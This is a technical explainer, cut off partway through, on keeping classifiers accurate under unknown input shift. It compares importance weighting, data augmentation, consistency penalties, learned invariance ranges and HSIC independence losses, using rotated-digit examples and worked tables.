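# Keeping classifiers accurate when inputs shift in unknown ways: data augmentation compared with invariance losses

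## The problem: inputs change after training and nobody knows how

A classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to an input, such as a digit to an image or a diagnosis to a scan. Machine learning builds classifiers from labelled examples. The standard theory assumes that the inputs a classifier receives in use come from the same distribution as its training examples, but this assumption often fails in practice. *TILT* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) gives medical diagnosis across patient populations, animal recognition across recording conditions and poverty prediction across regions as typical cases.

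There are two broad remedies. Data augmentation adds transformed copies of the training examples, usually with the same labels, so the classifier trains on something like the inputs it will meet. Invariance losses leave the data alone and change the quantity that training minimises, so the classifier's errors depend less on which input it receives. A developer who knows how the inputs will change has an obvious reason to choose augmentation, but the problem is harder when nobody can describe the change beforehand.

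### Upright digits in training, turned digits in use

For decades, researchers have used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, as a quick first test. Greenfeld and Shalit (2020), in *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, trained neural networks on 10,000 of these images, with the digits more or less upright. They tested the networks on digits rotated by a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees. A person can easily read a 7 tilted by 30 degrees, but every network lost a large part of its accuracy.

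The input (here the pixels) is $x$ and the label is $y$. The classifier's training data come from a source distribution, and the data it is used on come from a target distribution. Each distribution combines $P(x)$, how often each input occurs, with $P(y|x)$, the probability of each label given the input. Under covariate shift (a covariate is an input variable), $P(x)$ changes and $P(y|x)$ stays the same. The digit example qualifies because a 7 is still a 7 after a moderate rotation, even though its pixels change. A rotation of 180 degrees would not qualify, because it makes a 6 into a 9.

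The condition can also fail in less visible ways. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) describes a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, a laboratory result, and whether a doctor ordered the test. If the hospital starts testing everybody, an ordered test stops being a sign of illness. This changes $P(y|x)$ as well as the inputs, so a method that relies on a fixed $P(y|x)$ is not guaranteed to work.

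An unknown shift is a covariate shift for which the developer has no target data, labelled or unlabelled, during training. Greenfeld and Shalit call this "unsupervised covariate shift", and others call it "covariate-shift generalization".

### When ordinary training is safe and when it is not

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and outputs a probability $p_\theta(y|x)$ for each label. ERM looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

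$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, $\ell = -\log p_\theta(y_i|x_i)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, 0.7 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

This average estimates the expected loss on the source distribution. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) point out in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* that it is a biased estimate of the expected loss on the target distribution. Whether the bias does harm depends on the model.

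Suppose the model family contains the true $P(y|x)$ and the data are unlimited. At any single input, the expected cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A family that contains the truth can reach this minimum at every input at once, so any reweighting of the same inputs leads to the same classifier. Greenfeld and Shalit note that covariate shift is not a concern in this situation.

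With limited data the picture is slightly worse. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models with a fixed number of parameters whose family contains the truth. They proved that maximum likelihood on source data alone, which for a classifier is ERM with cross-entropy, has the best worst-case target error that any algorithm can reach, up to a constant factor. The excess target loss is of order

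$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}.$$

Here $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of source and target. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$ describes how uncertain the parameters remain after training on the source data, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ describes how much that uncertainty raises the target loss. For linear regression with $d$ standard normal inputs and a target mean that has moved by a distance $a$, the numerator is $a^2 + d$. With 100 inputs and a move of 30, the numerator rises from 100 to 1,000, so even the best possible method needs roughly ten times as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

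Input shift is a more serious problem when no model in the family is right everywhere. Training must then leave errors somewhere, and ERM leaves them where source inputs are rare. Greenfeld and Shalit give a small example in which the input is 0 or 1, the label equals the input, and only two predictors are available. One always outputs 1, and the other outputs $x - 0.01$, which has a squared error of 0.0001 on every input. If the input 0 appears less than once in 10,000 training examples, the constant predictor has the lower average error and ERM selects it. If the two frequencies are swapped after deployment, the constant predictor is wrong almost every time, while the other predictor's squared error is still 0.0001.

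Making a model more flexible does not by itself remove the difficulty. Gogolashvili and colleagues analysed kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. They showed that when the true function lies outside the family of functions the method can fit, the method converges to the best approximation for the source inputs, which generally differs from the best one for the target inputs. A richer family shrinks the difference because it comes closer to containing the true function.

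### Importance weighting, and why it needs target inputs

The classical correction is to weight each training example according to how common its input will be in use. In a made-up example, the source is 90% upright and 10% tilted digits, the target is 20% upright and 80% tilted, and the model family contains only two classifiers, A and B.

| | Upright | Tilted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 90% | 10% |
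| Share of target | 20% | 80% |
| Weight (target share divided by source share) | 0.22 | 8 |
| Error rate of A | 2% | 30% |
| Error rate of B | 6% | 8% |

On the source, A errs on 4.8% of images and B on 6.2%, so ordinary training returns A. On the target, A errs on 24.4% and B on 7.6%. In 1,000 source images, A makes 18 errors on the 900 upright ones and 30 on the 100 tilted ones. Multiplying each error by its weight gives 4 + 240 = 244 per 1,000, which equals A's target error rate. The same calculation for B gives 76. Training on the weighted errors therefore returns B, without any labelled images from the target.

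In general the weight is the ratio of densities, $w(x) = P_{\text{target}}(x)/P_{\text{source}}(x)$, and the identity behind the table is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(x)\,\ell].$$

*Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) showed that with enough data this ratio is the optimal weight when the model is wrong, and equal weights are optimal when the model is right. With moderate sample sizes, the best weights lie in between.

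The compromise is meant to limit variance. In the example, 100 tilted images carry 80% of the total weight, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 images (the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights) is only about 155. If tilted digits made up 1% of the source, it would drop to about 16. One remedy is to flatten the weights by raising the density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces this method to Shimodaira. The right amount of correction is hard to know. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), it depends on the severity of the shift, the tails of the density ratio, the accuracy of the estimated ratio, the noise and how wrong the model is.

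Importance weighting can also lose its effect in large neural networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights mattered early in training, but their effect faded, and for most ratios the result became indistinguishable from unweighted training. This is probably because a network that can fit every training example drives all the losses towards zero, so multiplying them by a weight changes little. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that a broad class of reweighting algorithms leaves such models close to the ERM solution, and that slight regularisation does not help. Weights are still useful for measuring error. According to *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026),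 an unbiased estimate of target error generally requires weighting, while finding the best predictor may not if the model is correctly specified.

None of this helps against an unknown shift. The numerator of the ratio is the target's input distribution, which developers normally estimate from a sample of unlabelled target inputs. Without that sample, they cannot fill in the table's row for target shares. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give the same reason why the standard method does not carry over in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*.

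### Inputs that the source never produces

The source in the made-up example contained some tilted digits, which also made the problem easier. The support of a distribution is, loosely, the set of inputs it can produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses a formal definition, in which an input belongs to the support if every open neighbourhood around it has positive probability. A shift can make some inputs inside the source support more common and others rarer. It can also confine the target to one part of that support, which gives everything else a weight of zero. Greenfeld and Shalit prove guarantees for both of these changes. But most of the rotated digits in their own test lie outside the source support, because handwriting slants a little but hardly anyone writes a 7 at 40 degrees. Computing the density ratio for those digits would mean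 dividing by zero.

The definition of covariate shift requires $P(y|x)$ to stay as it was in the source, but Chen and Xia point out that the source distribution determines $P(y|x)$ only within its support. Outside the support, any value of $P(y|x)$ is consistent with the source distribution, so the definition doesn't constrain it.

Suppose there are two labels, and two labelling rules that agree on every input in the source support and disagree on every input outside it. Both rules produce the same training data. On inputs outside the support, any classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them. More source data or a better optimiser cannot help.

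Even unlabelled target data do not fully solve this problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents theorems by Ben-David and colleagues showing that a learner's target error can exceed one half with high probability, even when covariate shift holds and the model family can barely separate source inputs from target inputs. In those constructions, no single classifier in the family does well on both distributions.

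So every method that works on new inputs relies on some assumption, which can be about the form of the model. Ge and colleagues give a logistic regression example in which the source inputs lie on a sphere and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved sideways by a distance proportional to $r$, so almost every target input is outside the source support. The excess loss still grows only like $(d + r^2)/n$, because the formula for $P(y|x)$ is known except for its parameters, and the source data are enough to estimate those. Nobody has such a formula for images of digits.

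*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes structure in how images arise, with two kinds of hidden factors generating each image. Some factors determine the label and keep values familiar from the source. The rest, such as lighting or camera angle, move outside the source range and don't affect the label. If these moving factors touch only some pixels, as a new background does, the label can be recoverable however large the change. If they can alter every pixel, as rotation can, recovery requires well-separated classes and a moderate change. A 6 turned by 20 degrees still looks more like other 6s than like a 9, but a 6 turned by 150 degrees does not. The analysis needs at least one target image, and an unknown shift provides none.

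### How much the developer knows

At one extreme, the developer knows how the inputs will change. For example, digits will be rotated by angles spread evenly between −45 and 45 degrees. Greenfeld and Shalit acknowledge that the standard approach is then to rotate the training images by angles from the same range, so that the training data covers rotated digits. Each rotated image can keep its original label because the developer knows that a rotated 7 is still a 7, which could not be learned from the source data.

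Often the developer knows only the type of change, for example that a camera will tilt but not how far. Too narrow a range of angles leaves some target digits outside the support, and too wide a range makes 6s and 9s hard to tell apart. Thams and colleagues formalise this problem for a fixed model. The developer uses domain knowledge to choose which mechanism may change, measures the change with a parameter $\delta$, and computes the worst expected loss over all $\delta$ within some bound. In their hospital example, $\delta$ shifts the log-odds that a doctor orders the test, with separate values for sick and healthy patients. Without a bound, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. The result therefore depends heavily on the bound, which has to come from somebody who knows hospitals. Their shifts also stay inside the source support, so reweighting can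 in principle estimate the loss, although the estimate becomes very noisy for large shifts.

At the other extreme, the developer has only upright digits and suspects that something will change. Greenfeld and Shalit had this setting in mind for their digit test, which used only upright images for training and introduced rotations at test time. The developer has no range of angles to sample from and no target distribution to weight towards. The developer can still change the loss, but a new loss needs an assumption about the shift, just as augmentation does. Xu and colleagues, for example, require an unknown target to have the same support as the source, which rules out a digit at an angle that the source never contains.

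## Data augmentation: how it produces robustness and what it assumes

Training on altered copies goes back at least to the early 1990s. The support vector machine, one of the leading classifiers of that decade, separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The position of the boundary depends only on the training examples closest to it, the support vectors. Schölkopf, Burges and Vapnik (1996), in *Incorporating invariances in support vector learning machines*, pointed out that the method could not use prior knowledge about transformations, for example that a digit moved slightly to the left is still the same digit. They proposed applying the transformations to the support vectors.

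In *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, Burges and Schölkopf trained a machine on MNIST, moved its support vectors by one pixel in each of four directions, and trained a second machine on the moved copies. The error rate on 10,000 test digits fell from 1.4% to 1.0%. Training took twice as long, and so did classifying a digit, because the second machine had about twice as many support vectors.

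Burges and Schölkopf also considered building the knowledge directly into the algorithm. Artificial examples slow training because they enlarge the training set and are highly correlated, but they work with any learning algorithm and any known invariance, which is still a large part of their appeal. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) gives convolutional neural networks as an example of building the knowledge in. The architecture of these networks copes with shifted images but not with rotated ones, and each further transformation needs a new design. With augmentation, the developer only has to write a function that rotates an image.

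The test digits in the 1996 experiment came from the same distribution as the training digits, so the lower error rate shows better use of limited data but is little evidence of robustness to a shift. Augmentation can help with both, but for different reasons.

### The augmented objective

Let $g$ be a transformation, $gx$ the transformed input, and $Q$ the distribution from which the developer draws transformations, such as rotations by an angle spread evenly between −45 and 45 degrees. Augmented training looks for

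$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}\big[\ell(g x_i, y_i; \theta)\big].$$

In the usual procedure, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the program estimates the inner average by sampling instead of computing it exactly. At each step, it takes a small batch of training examples, applies a new random transformation to each, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the transformed batch. On average, this moves the parameters in the same direction as the full objective would, and the program never has to store the transformed copies.

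Under covariate shift the objective has a simple interpretation. Suppose that target inputs really do arise when somebody takes a source input and applies a transformation drawn from $Q$, and that the labels stay correct. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ell(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}[\ell(gx,y)],$$

so augmented training minimises an unbiased estimate of the target loss. Unlike importance weighting, augmentation can go beyond the source support, because $g$ creates new inputs. In return the developer has to supply $g$ and $Q$.

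The objective also pushes the model towards invariance. Every copy of a 7 has the label 7, so a model with almost no loss on all the copies must output 7 for each of them. But this invariance is a by-product of fitting the copies, because the objective has no term that rewards treating them alike. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, measured how much a model trained on the copies can still treat them differently. They trained a small network on MNIST digits and copies rotated by 60 degrees, then tested each digit at 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, counting it as correct only if the network got all five right. Augmentation raised accuracy by this standard from 28.9% to 93.6%.

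They also computed an invariance score. For each image, they found the images with the most similar network outputs and counted how many were rotated copies of it. The score can range from 0.2 to 1, and augmentation raised it only from 0.21 to 0.58. The score is strict because tiny differences in output can change which images are closest. Still, the network classified most rotated digits correctly while giving noticeably different outputs to copies of the same digit.

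### Lower variance, and what that leaves open

Chen and colleagues explain the gain on unshifted data with group theory. The orbit of an input is the set of all its transformed versions, for example one digit at every angle. Write $\bar\ell(x)$ for the average loss over the orbit of $x$. If the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged, the variance of the loss splits into two parts:

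$$\mathrm{Var}\,\ell(x) = \mathrm{Var}\,\bar\ell(x) + \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{g}\,\ell(gx).$$

The last term is the variation among copies of the same digit, and augmentation removes it. Suppose there are two equally common digits, each with two equally common tilts. The model's losses are 0.2 and 0.6 on the first digit, and 0.4 and 1.2 on the second. The variance over all four images is 0.14, while the two orbit averages, 0.4 and 0.8, have a variance of 0.04. Estimating the expected loss to a given precision therefore takes 3.5 times as many training images without augmentation as with it. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same decomposition and also proves a generalisation bound for augmented training.

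Augmentation also makes the training gradients less noisy, and the benefit can be large. Chen and colleagues analyzed a two-layer network with $d$ inputs, where circularly shifting the inputs leaves the answer unchanged. In their simulations, augmentation improved statistical efficiency by a factor of about $d/2$.

All of this assumes that a transformed input is as probable as the original, which is not true of upright digits rotated by 40 degrees. Chen and colleagues extended their results to data that are only approximately invariant. Averaging over copies still reduces variance, but it adds a bias, which they bound with a Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If the bias is larger than the reduction in variance, augmentation makes the model worse on source data. But when the goal is to classify rotated digits, the bias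 is intended, because it moves the training objective away from the source distribution and toward the target. The variance theorem does not establish whether the new objective matches the target.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, address generalisation beyond the source more directly. They consider data in which a hidden cause affects both the input and the label. For example, if pupils at one school write with a strong slant and also write more 7s, a classifier trained in the ordinary way may treat slant as evidence for a 7. Rotating the training digits at random weakens the link between slant and label. Akbar and colleagues show that if a transformation does not change the output of the true labelling function, augmenting the data with it is equivalent to intervening on the process that generates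 the inputs. This can reduce the bias from the hidden cause, provided that the transformation changes the misleading features. Their proofs cover linear models with unlimited data, and the developer still needs to know beforehand which transformations leave the labelling function's output unchanged.

### The argument for augmentation and how it can fail

Augmentation protects against shift under three assumptions, each of which can be false. Each transformation must preserve the label, the chosen range of transformations must cover the target inputs, and the model must fit the enlarged training set. If all three hold, the model classifies the transformed copies correctly. Because target inputs resemble those copies, it classifies them correctly too, apart from the usual error of learning from a finite sample.

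Whether a transformation keeps the label correct depends on the task. Changing an object's colour is fine if the task is to name its shape, but not if the task is to name its colour. Rotation can cause the same problem. If a typeface's 9 is exactly an upside-down 6, and the training digits are rotated by every angle, an image that looks like an upright 9 is as likely to be labelled 6 as 9. The best possible model then gives each label a probability of one half, even on upright digits that a model trained without rotation would have classified perfectly. More data would not help, because the rotated copies would still have contradictory labels.

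When a transformation changes an image's correct label, the developer can sometimes fix the problem by changing the label too. In a test in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021), the augmentation turned each 6 upside down and relabelled it as a 9, and vice versa. This works only if the developer knows exactly how the transformation affects the label.

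Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on rotations outside the range chosen for augmentation. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and trained only on clockwise rotations of 0 to 60 degrees. They trained one network on the original photographs and copies rotated by 60 degrees, and another at each step on whichever of five angles (0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees) gave the highest loss. The table shows both networks' accuracy at five test angles, with anticlockwise rotations as negative numbers.

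| Training | −60° | −30° | 0° | 30° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotations | 22.0% | 38.7% | 83.6% | 45.6% | 25.8% |
| Originals and copies at 60° | 22.3% | 43.2% | 81.2% | 59.7% | 79.2% |
| Hardest of five angles, 0° to 60° | 33.8% | 38.4% | 74.7% | 87.8% | 86.3% |

Training on copies rotated 60 degrees clockwise raised accuracy at that angle from 26% to 79%, but barely helped with photographs rotated 60 degrees counterclockwise. Accuracy at 30 degrees clockwise was only 60%, so a range with the right endpoints is not enough if the copies inside it are too sparse. Training on the hardest angle fixed this weakness at intermediate angles and helped somewhat at 60 degrees counterclockwise, but lowered accuracy on upright photographs by nine points. A badly chosen transformation can also do harm. In the test by Huang and colleagues, the upside-down copies generally lowered accuracy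 on digits rotated by 0 to 60 degrees.

The model must also be able to fit the augmented copies. If no model in the family classifies them all correctly, training tends to leave errors at the angles that are rare under $Q$, just as ERM does with rare source inputs. In that case, augmenting over a much wider range of angles than the target contains lowers accuracy at the target's angles.

Training may fail to find a good solution even when the network is flexible enough to represent one. Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits at different contrasts, including negative images, again using the hardest version at each step. Accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to 84.0%. When they added a penalty for treating a digit and its copy differently, the same architecture reached 99.4% on ordinary digits and 98.9% when each digit appeared in its worst version, so the architecture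 was evidently flexible enough. Part of the improvement may be because the penalty compares each hard copy with its original, which keeps the originals in the training.

### Consistency penalties

A consistency penalty adds the reward for invariance that the augmented objective lacks. For an example $(x,y)$ and its transformed copy $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$, Huang and colleagues write the general form as

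$$\tfrac12\,\ell(x,y;\theta) + \tfrac12\,\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y;\theta) + \lambda\, D(x,\tilde x).$$

The first two terms are ordinary augmentation. The third measures how differently the model treats the pair, and $\lambda$ sets how much this matters.

Wang and colleagues recommend the squared distance between the two sets of logits, the scores $f(x)$ that a network computes for the classes before turning them into probabilities:

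$$D_{\text{sq}} = \lVert f(x) - f(\tilde x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The justification for the penalty is a bound on the error that remains when each input undergoes the worst transformation in a chosen set. Under several assumptions, this error is at most the training error, plus the distance between the model's outputs on the original inputs and on their worst transformed copies, plus a term that depends on the size of the model family and the sample. The bound uses absolute differences between probabilities, but the penalty uses squared differences between logits because these are easier to optimise. The theory therefore motivates the penalty but does not apply to it exactly.

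On the rotated photographs, the penalty raised accuracy at −60 degrees from 22% to 32% for the network trained on copies at 60 degrees, and from 34% to 40% for the one trained on the hardest angles. Some of the benefit therefore extended beyond the training range, but both networks remained far below the 80% or more they reached at 60 degrees clockwise.

Another choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two probability distributions over the classes $k$:

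$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_k p_\theta(k|x)\,\log\frac{p_\theta(k|x)}{p_\theta(k|\tilde x)}.$$

This penalty is zero only if the model assigns the same probabilities to both images. Neither it nor the squared distance uses the labels. If the developer turns a 6 into a 9 and changes the label, both penalties still push the model to give the two images the same output, which is now wrong.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, allow groups of any size. Their method, CoRe, distinguishes core features, whose distribution within a class is stable, from style features such as rotation, brightness or image quality, whose distribution may change. It puts images into a group $S_j$ if they have the same class and the same identifier, which could be the number of the original photograph or the identity of the person in it. The penalty is the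 average variance of the predictions within the $m$ groups:

$$D_{\text{CoRe}} = \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \frac{1}{|S_j|}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(f(x_i)-\mu_j\big)^2,$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean prediction in group $j$. For a group of two, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so with one copy per image CoRe is the squared-distance penalty up to a constant. Another version uses the variance of the loss instead of the prediction.

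For logistic regression on images that depend linearly on style, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen proved that the loss of ordinary training grows without limit as the style shift grows. They also proved that CoRe with an infinitely strong penalty approaches the best achievable worst-case loss as the sample grows, provided that there are enough grouped examples for the number of style features. For small shifts of size $\xi$, the worst-case loss is approximately the ordinary loss plus $\sqrt{\xi}$ times the average standard deviation of the loss within groups. A developer can use this approximation to choose the penalty strength for an expected shift. But $\xi$ measures the shift relative to the variation within groups. If the rotation of images within each group varies by only a degree or two, a 40-degree rotation is too large a shift for the approximation to apply.

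Huang and colleagues compare losses directly. Their DAIR-SQ penalty is

$$D_{\text{DAIR-SQ}} = \Big(\sqrt{\ell(x,y;\theta)} - \sqrt{\ell(\tilde x,\tilde y;\theta)}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose model A gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on an upright 7 and 0.30 on a rotated copy, while model B gives it 0.52 on both.

| | Loss, upright | Loss, rotated | Average loss | DAIR-SQ penalty | Total for $\lambda=1$ |
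|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.11 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Model B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 |

The average loss is the same for both models, so augmentation alone gives no reason to choose B. But B classifies both images correctly, since no other label can have a probability above 0.48, while A may well misclassify the rotated one. Adding the penalty gives B the lower total loss. The penalty would also be zero for a model that gave the correct label a probability of 0.1 on both images, so the objective still needs the ordinary loss terms.

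The square roots matter early in training. If the losses on a pair are 4 and 3, their plain difference is 1 but the DAIR-SQ penalty is only 0.07. If the losses are 1 and 0, both quantities equal 1. For the same difference in loss, the penalty is therefore weak while both losses are high and becomes stronger as the model improves. With the plain difference as the penalty and a large $\lambda$, the model in the 6-and-9 test degenerated towards random guessing.

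Because DAIR-SQ uses only the probability of the correct label, it still makes sense when the transformation changes that label, but it also constrains the model less. For example, a model could give the correct label, 7, a probability of 0.6 on both the upright and rotated images, but put the remaining 0.4 on 1 for the upright image and on 9 for the rotated one. DAIR-SQ would then be zero, while the KL and squared-distance penalties would be positive.

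None of these formulas specifies which transformation to use. Wang and colleagues assume a given set of transformations, and Huang and colleagues assume a given function that produces the copies. A penalty on pairs of upright and rotated digits does not specifically address blur. CoRe is a partial exception, because its groups can come from real data. If a collection contains several photographs of the same person, nobody has to list how they differ, but the photographs must show the relevant variation and somebody must know which ones show the same person. A set of upright digits by unidentified writers has no such groups, so the CoRe penalty is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. When the developer knows the transformation, CoRe treats the copies of each image as a group, and Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report that it then needs fewer copies to reach the same test error.

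### When the type of change is known but its range is not

Suppose a developer expects rotated digits but cannot say how far they will turn. Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, treat the range as one more parameter to fit. In their method, Augerino, the developer supplies $k$ kinds of transformation, and a vector $r$ contains the maximum size of each. The program draws a vector $\epsilon$ of random numbers between −1 and 1 and applies each transformation with size $\epsilon_j r_j$. Gradient descent can then adjust $r$ together with the model's parameters:

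$$\min_{\theta,\,r}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\ell(g_{\epsilon r}\,x_i, y_i;\theta)\big] - \lambda \lVert r\rVert^2.$$

When the trained model classifies a new image, it averages its predictions over several random transformations of that image.

The last term rewards wide ranges. Without it, nothing would push the ranges wider, since a flexible network can fit upright digits just as well with no rotations. As long as the rotated copies keep their labels, widening the range barely changes the training loss, so even a small $\lambda$ is enough to widen it. Once copies of one class begin to look like another, the loss rises steeply and the widening stops. This is why the exact value of $\lambda$ made little difference in most of the experiments.

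Benton and colleagues tested Augerino on three data sets. On MNIST digits rotated by arbitrary angles, it learned a range covering the full circle and reached a test accuracy of 98.9%. Since 6s and 9s make up about a fifth of MNIST, this shows that handwritten 6s and 9s differ enough for a network to tell most of them apart at any angle. The second data set showed two video-game characters either roughly upright or roughly upside down, and the label depended on both character and orientation. Augerino learned a range of about 45 degrees, the largest that kept every image in the correct half. In the third, the label was the angle of a photographed face, so any random rotation would make the label wrong, and the learned range shrank to 0.003 radians, or about a fifth of a degree.

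These experiments show that training data can be used to identify which rotations conflict with the labels. They provide weaker evidence about unknown shifts because the training images in all three already included rotations like those in the test. Benton and colleagues explain that if the 6s in a training set are already tilted by up to 45 degrees, Augerino can add about another 45 before some of them resemble 9s. By the same reasoning, it could rotate perfectly upright digits by about 90 degrees, or more if the handwriting keeps the classes distinct. This would cover the test by Greenfeld and Shalit, where digits turn by up to 45 degrees, but only because Augerino is designed to find the widest range compatible with the labels, regardless of the target. That range also depends on which classes the training set contains, so without any 9s, Augerino could turn the 6s upside down.

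Augerino can only adjust transformations that the developer has supplied. For images, Benton and colleagues used shifts, rotations, changes of scale and shears. To help the network cope with changes in brightness and contrast, they had to write formulas for these as well.

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2020), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, search for difficult settings instead of fitting a range. They describe each image by a vector of attributes $\alpha$, such as angle, scale and position, and start from the objective

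$$\min_\theta \sum_{i} \max_{|\delta|\le\epsilon} \ell(x_{\alpha_i+\delta}, y_i;\theta).$$

Here $\epsilon$ bounds the change in attributes, and $x_{\alpha_i+\delta}$ is the image after the change. A solution would limit the loss on the training images for every change within the bound, including changes that produce combinations of attributes absent from the source. Earlier adversarial methods, such as that of Volpi and colleagues, alter pixels directly, and small pixel changes cannot imitate a large rotation.

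The search requires a function that changes the chosen attributes and has usable gradients. For rotation, scale and position, a standard component with six adjustable numbers is enough. For an object's shape or material, Gokhale and colleagues used a generative network that had learned to edit images. Training begins with only the original images. At regular intervals, the program takes a sample of them, adjusts their attributes in several gradient steps, and adds the resulting images to the training set.

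These steps differ from the formula, which uses the copies with the highest classification loss. The algorithm instead lowers the classification loss while increasing the distance from the original, both in the attributes and in the network's internal features. It therefore favours copies that are far from the original but that the current classifier still recognises as the same class. This guards against copies whose label has changed, since a 6 that now looks like a 9 has a high loss. It may also steer the search away from valid copies that the classifier cannot yet recognise, such as a 7 at 40 degrees, even though these would be the most useful for training. The formula's worst-case guarantee does not automatically apply to the algorithm.

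Gokhale and colleagues report better results than competing methods on transformed digits, rendered objects and corrupted photographs, without using any test data in training. The method can find difficult angles and difficult combinations of angle, scale and position, but it cannot detect that the attribute list is incomplete. If the developer lists only those three attributes and the camera goes out of focus, the search will not have produced any blurred digits for the classifier to learn from.

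## Losses that make errors independent of inputs: the method and its guarantees

The HSIC-loss of Greenfeld and Shalit uses only the source data and the model's residuals, where a residual is the label, coded as numbers, minus the prediction. It does not require anyone to supply transformations, as augmentation does, or a list of attributes, as a search for difficult settings does. Training with this loss searches for a model whose residuals are statistically independent of the inputs. The residuals of such a model have the same distribution at every input, so its average error stays the same when the frequency of each input changes. If residuals were larger for some inputs, the average error would be higher on a target with more of those inputs.

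### Origin in causal inference

The idea comes from research on telling causes from effects. Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference*, studied data of the form

$$Y = f(X) + E,$$

where the noise $E$ is independent of the input $X$. Suppose a researcher has the altitude and average temperature of many weather stations and wants to know which variable influences the other. The researcher can fit temperature as a function of altitude, and also altitude as a function of temperature. In the causal direction, the residuals of a good fit are independent of the input. In the other direction they usually are not.

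An earlier version of this test fitted the function with standard regression and then checked the residuals. Mooij and colleagues objected that standard methods assume a particular noise distribution, which is usually unknown. For example, squared error suits Gaussian noise and absolute error suits Laplacian noise. They proposed choosing the function that makes the residuals as independent of the input as possible.

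One experiment compared three regression methods on 300 points drawn from $Y = X^2 + E$ with skewed, exponential noise. The fitted curves looked about equally good, but an independence test found clear dependence between the inputs and the residuals for least squares (p = 0.001) and Gaussian process regression (p = 0.003). It found none for the new method (p = 0.55). On eight real pairs of variables, the new method identified the causal direction correctly in six.

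Mooij and colleagues did not consider changes in the input distribution. Greenfeld and Shalit applied the idea to unknown shifts, proved guarantees for it, and computed the loss on small batches so that they could use it to train neural networks.

### Measuring dependence with kernels

Covariance is the simplest measure of dependence, but it can miss a relationship. For example, if the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have residuals 1, 0 and 1, the input determines the residual, but their covariance is zero because the contributions from −1 and 1 cancel. A stricter test is whether $s(X)$ and $t(R)$ have zero covariance for all bounded continuous functions $s$ and $t$. If they do, the input $X$ and the residual $R$ are independent. Kernels make it possible to test this without checking every pair of functions one by one.

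A kernel is a function that measures how similar two objects are. The Gaussian kernel $k(a,b) = \exp(-\gamma\,(a-b)^2)$ equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, more quickly when $\gamma$ is large. Every kernel defines a space of functions built from weighted sums of the similarity curves $k(a,\cdot)$. Each function in the space has a norm, which is larger for functions that are taller or change more abruptly.

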